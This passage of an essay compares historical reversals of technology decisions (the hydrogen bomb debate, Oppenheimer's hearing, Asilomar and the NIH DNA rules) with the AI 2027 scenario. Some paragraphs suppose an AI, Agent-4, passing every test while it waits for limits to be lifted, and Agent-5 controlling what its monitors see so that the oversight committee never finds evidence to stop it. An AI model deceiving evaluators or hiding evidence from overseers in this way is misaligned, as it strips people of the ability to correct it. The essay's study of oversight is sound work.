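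Bard wrote on 27 June, 40 days before Hiroshima, so there was time to act. But he was one of eight members, he left his Navy post within days, and no known discussion of his plan followed. The Allies warned Japan on 26 July, the day after the attack order, according to Atomic Archive. Their declaration threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but didn't mention the atomic bomb or the emperor's future, the two things Bard most wanted Japan to be told about.

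### The GAC after October 1949

The GAC met again on 2 and 3 December 1949, five weeks after its report, and no member wanted to change position. The majority endorsed a memorandum by John Manley, the committee's secretary, who saw no military need for the Super and expected an American programme to help the Soviets with theirs. Manley had favoured the Super in early October.

DuBridge sent Lilienthal an estimate of what the Super would be worth. It would destroy 100 times the area of a fission bomb, but he thought about 30 fission bombs could do the same job on any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissile material of four fission bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. Building one would therefore mean giving up eight fission bombs for a weapon that did the work of 30, an advantage of nearly four to one. DuBridge cut this to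 two or three to one after allowing for other costs. His figures still slightly favoured the Super, so his case against it rested more on other grounds. He thought it was only good for annihilating large cities, and that if America's moral position was already bad, the country should improve it instead of making it worse.

The AEC's commissioners held their positions less firmly. On 27 January 1950 Smyth, who had voted against the Super in November, implied to Congress's joint committee that he might now support it. Pike, another opponent, no longer knew what his views were. When Truman overruled the GAC four days later, the majority against the Super among the commissioners above it had already begun to break up.

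Public opinion did not bring a second reversal. A poll around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of Truman's decision and 18% against. By March, 68% wanted to seek international control before going ahead. That month Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production, before anyone knew whether a Super would work. One reason was the confession of the spy Klaus Fuchs, which Truman had learned of the day after his announcement. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had known anything useful about the Super, and told officials that the Soviets were "marvelous indeed" if they had made progress from his information.

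Truman's order is easier to understand in the light of how often the scientists themselves had changed sides.

| Scientist | Before Hiroshima | September 1945 | 1947 to September 1949 | October 1949 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | For, reluctantly | Against | Accepted the 1951 design |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against | Helped with the calculations |
| Conant | For, with doubts | – | For, uneasily | Against | Still uneasy in 1952 |
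| Lawrence | For | Against | – | For | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to tests in 1954 |

Fermi changed sides four times in about six years. Galison and Bernstein argue against dividing the scientists into two fixed camps, and connect their shifts to Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control in late 1946, the Soviet test, the Korean War and the weapon design of 1951. Most of these events were political and gave no new information about what a Super would do to a city. The GAC had supported slow work on the Super for more than two years before opposing it, so the date of the meeting mattered as well as the membership. The date also matters for the 6–4 vote in AI 2027, because two people could reverse the result by changing sides.

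### The Teller–Ulam design

The Super looked close to hopeless for most of 1950. Calculations by Ulam and Fermi indicated that the fusion reaction in deuterium would die out rather than sustain itself. More tritium would help, but in November AEC chairman Gordon Dean told Congress that making one Super might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary bombs. A year earlier, DuBridge had put the number at eight. A panel under Oppenheimer then judged that nobody was likely to develop the weapon within five years.

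In early 1951 Ulam took an idea to Teller, who combined it with his own work. Their report of 9 March proposed using the fission bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel instead of only heating it. The bomb's intense X-rays travel faster than its blast, and the design uses their energy to squeeze a separate mass of fuel to very high density before the explosion tears everything apart. Closely packed nuclei fuse faster, so the fuel can release its energy before it cools or scatters. By 4 April Teller had a paper design for a new type of bomb that needed far less tritium.

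In mid-June Oppenheimer hosted a meeting at Princeton for all five AEC commissioners, five of the nine GAC members and the weapons scientists. Teller was not on the list of speakers but insisted on being heard. He later said that Oppenheimer had "warmly supported this new approach". The meeting took place about 19 months after Oppenheimer signed the statement that nobody should ever produce a Super. Bethe now joined the effort, and Rabi did some consulting for a related project at Princeton.

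Oppenheimer explained himself at his 1954 hearing by saying that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their "technical success". He added that this had happened with the atomic bomb too.

The new design resolved the GAC's doubts about feasibility and cost, but not the majority's moral objection, and it made the danger to civilians more real. The majority had written that the bomb should "never" be produced, so a working design was no reason for them to change their minds. Fermi, Rabi and Bethe were more consistent. Fermi and Rabi had made their refusal conditional from the start. Bethe had always allowed that he might work on the bomb if the Soviets seemed likely to get it first, and the new design would work for them too.

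Something similar happens to the Oversight Committee in the race branch of *AI 2027*. Copies of Agent-5 produce "chillingly clear prototypes" of what it could do with more autonomy, from running power plants to winning the arms race, and the committee is jubilant. The prototypes show that Agent-5 is capable, but the doubt had been about its goals.

### The last attempts to stop

In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA tried to prevent the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb. Its members thought the United States and the Soviet Union might still agree to ban such tests before it took place, and that neither side could develop the weapon without testing. They found no support in Washington. Truman, who had started the programme in a seven-minute meeting, tried to delay the test until after the November election. AEC advisers concluded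 that even a brief postponement would be too wasteful, and the test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote.

Eisenhower was the next to seriously consider proposing a halt to testing, after the Bravo test of March 1954 killed one crew member of a Japanese fishing boat and injured the rest. He feared that the world would think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The GAC had warned in 1949 that the hydrogen bomb would damage the country's reputation. In June he accepted advice against a halt from his Defense Secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman.

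### The price of opposition

Oppenheimer's opponents first tried to remove him from the GAC. In the spring of 1952, Urey and three other chemists wrote to Truman opposing his reappointment, and Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his military advisory work. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or DuBridge when their terms ended that summer.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to Senator McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the Super in 1949. The AEC held a hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance the next spring. The hearing board also considered his Communist friends and relatives and a false story he had told security officers during the war. All eight witnesses who testified against him had supported the Super, but five other supporters testified for him, and another, Arthur Compton, sent a letter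 in his defence.

Teller claimed that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945 the country would have had the hydrogen bomb about four years sooner. Bethe answered that the decisive idea had come from inspiration nobody could have scheduled, and that only "technical ignorance" had held up the work at Los Alamos after Truman's order. If Bethe was right, the opposition caused very little delay. The AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in June 1954 anyway, with Smyth dissenting. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's weapons work, voided the decision in December 2022, 68 years after it was made.

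Conant and DuBridge had signed the same report and kept their careers, so opposition alone did not ruin people. Still, the case gives members of similar committees a reason to consider who will read the minutes. A member who votes to stop may have to defend that vote alone if the project goes ahead anyway, while one who wrongly votes to continue shares the blame with the majority.

### How NIH loosened the rules on recombinant DNA

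The Asilomar organizers expected to relax their rules if the risks turned out smaller than they feared. Evidence that the risks were smaller came in over the three years after NIH issued its guidelines.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, at first favored caution and spent much of two years building a weakened strain of *E. coli* for the riskier experiments. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of NIH that his work had convinced him the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, posed no real danger. It survived poorly in the human gut and lacked many of the traits a bacterium needs to cause disease. That June a meeting of specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain.

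NIH also tested the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from polyoma, a virus that is highly infectious in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria caused little or no infection.

NIH issued the first major revision of its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978. It lowered the required containment for many experiments and exempted some kinds, and further revisions followed in 1980 and 1982. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organizers, joined Allan Campbell of Stanford in proposing to make the rules voluntary. NIH's advisers did not accept the proposal, and grants still depend on compliance.

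The evidence was less clear-cut than this sequence suggests. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* that accounts of the Falmouth meeting exaggerated how much the participants agreed, since they were still unsure whether K-12 could pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria. Biologists also wanted fewer rules, and new companies such as Genentech expected to make money from the technique, so self-interest and evidence both favored easing them. But the claims could be tested on mice and bacteria, and decades of work since have produced no known epidemic from recombinant DNA. This is the only reversal in the three cases in which people eased a restraint because tests had shown the danger to be smaller than they feared.

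An AI company could copy part of the method by relaxing its limits on a suspect system in small steps, with a test before each one. But Agent-4, unlike *E. coli*, knows what result the researchers hope to see, so it could pass every test while it waited for the limits to be lifted.

### Thirteen years in 93 days

At Agent-4's rate of a year's progress every week, the historical intervals look very different.

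| Interval | Real time | Progress at Agent-4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee's first advice on the Soviets to its change | 21 days | 3 years |
| Bard's memorandum to Hiroshima | 40 days | Nearly 6 years |
| GAC's report to Truman's order | 93 days | 13 years |
| Asilomar moratorium | 216 days | 31 years |
| Asilomar conference to NIH's first major loosening | 199 weeks | 199 years |

The last rows are arithmetic, not a forecast. *AI 2027* expects Agent-4 to reach the limits of its basic design soon, after which further progress requires a new kind of system, Agent-5. It also allows that events could run five times slower, in which case the 93 days would contain a little under three years of progress. In the slowdown branch, Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, so the same delay would contain about five years of progress.

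If the committee voted in mid-October 2027 and was overruled 93 days later, the reversal would come in mid-January 2028, when people in the race branch have probably already lost their last chance of control. Of the real reversals in the first table, only the Interim Committee's change of advice on the Soviets was fast enough to come in time, and it was the least important. OpenAI paused and resumed its training within 11 days in 2026, so a company can move faster than the governments of the 1940s did. But OpenAI paused after an incident it had noticed, while Agent-5 makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would make it stop.

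### What could still be undone

Truman could have stopped the first atomic bomb with a single order at any time before the crew released it. He did not withdraw the blanket permission to drop further bombs until 16 days after Handy signed the order granting it, and by then American bombers had destroyed two cities.

As Smyth had argued, a refusal of the Super would have been easy to undo. Truman could have started the programme in any later month, losing the time in between. His order to go ahead became harder to reverse each year, as laboratories hired staff and the armed services made plans. After the first full-scale test, cancelling the programme would not have erased the knowledge that the design worked.

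The Asilomar organizers relied on weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, because biologists could kill bacteria in a flask with heat or bleach but could not recall a harmful strain that had spread. The weakened bacteria kept most mistakes reversible while the experiments continued.

People can probably still switch off Agent-4 when the committee votes, and even Agent-5 in December, but by then most of them don't want to. Senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and within months losing it would feel like working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Safety researchers who predicted disaster are mocked.

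In the invented figures used earlier for the race with China, continuing had an expected loss of 30. If the committee would notice and correct its error in time in half the cases where continuing was a mistake, the loss falls to 15. The chief executive's compromise of more monitoring depends on such corrections. If the system under suspicion controls what its monitors see, the chance of correction drops towards zero and the loss rises back towards 30.

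### Three cases are not a base rate

The main decision was reversed in two of the three real cases, but three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such decisions are reversed. Even if they were a random sample of independent cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 99%. The two nuclear cases were not independent, since they shared several participants. The count also depends on what one treats as a decision. In a single meeting, the Interim Committee kept its advice on using the bomb but changed its advice on telling the Soviets.

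The way these cases became famous distorts the picture further. Historians know the GAC's debate well partly because the government published the transcript of Oppenheimer's hearing. A project that officials quietly drop leaves much less to read. The GAC's October 1949 report also endorsed preparations for radiological warfare, which means contaminating an area with radioactive material. The US Army tested such weapons in Utah, then gave up the programme in the 1950s, and few people outside the field have heard of it.

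Katja Grace, who helped found the research group AI Impacts, concluded in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Asilomar was a poor example of averting a danger, because the danger turned out to be small. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists can pause than that pausing saves lives. Her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* lists technologies that people have held back despite their possible value, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering, nuclear energy and much medical research. Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied restraint in geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

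These examples show that restraint can last for decades even where someone stands to gain from breaking it. They also make a vote by ten people look unusual, because the restraint came mostly from public opposition, professional disapproval, regulation and cost, often in many countries at once, and no single committee could reverse it. That kind of restraint takes far longer to build than the time the Oversight Committee has.

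More recent halts in biology resemble Asilomar more closely. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed after a year. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for similar work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and lifted the pause in December 2017. Both halts lasted longer than the 1974 moratorium, and both ended with new rules for reviewing the work.

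Adding such cases gives a fuller range of outcomes but still no rate. Grace and Heninger searched for cases of restraint, so their lists omit proposed halts that were ignored. Estimating a rate would require a list of every serious proposal to stop a technology, however it ended. Even that list would consist mostly of technologies that could not influence the people deciding about them.
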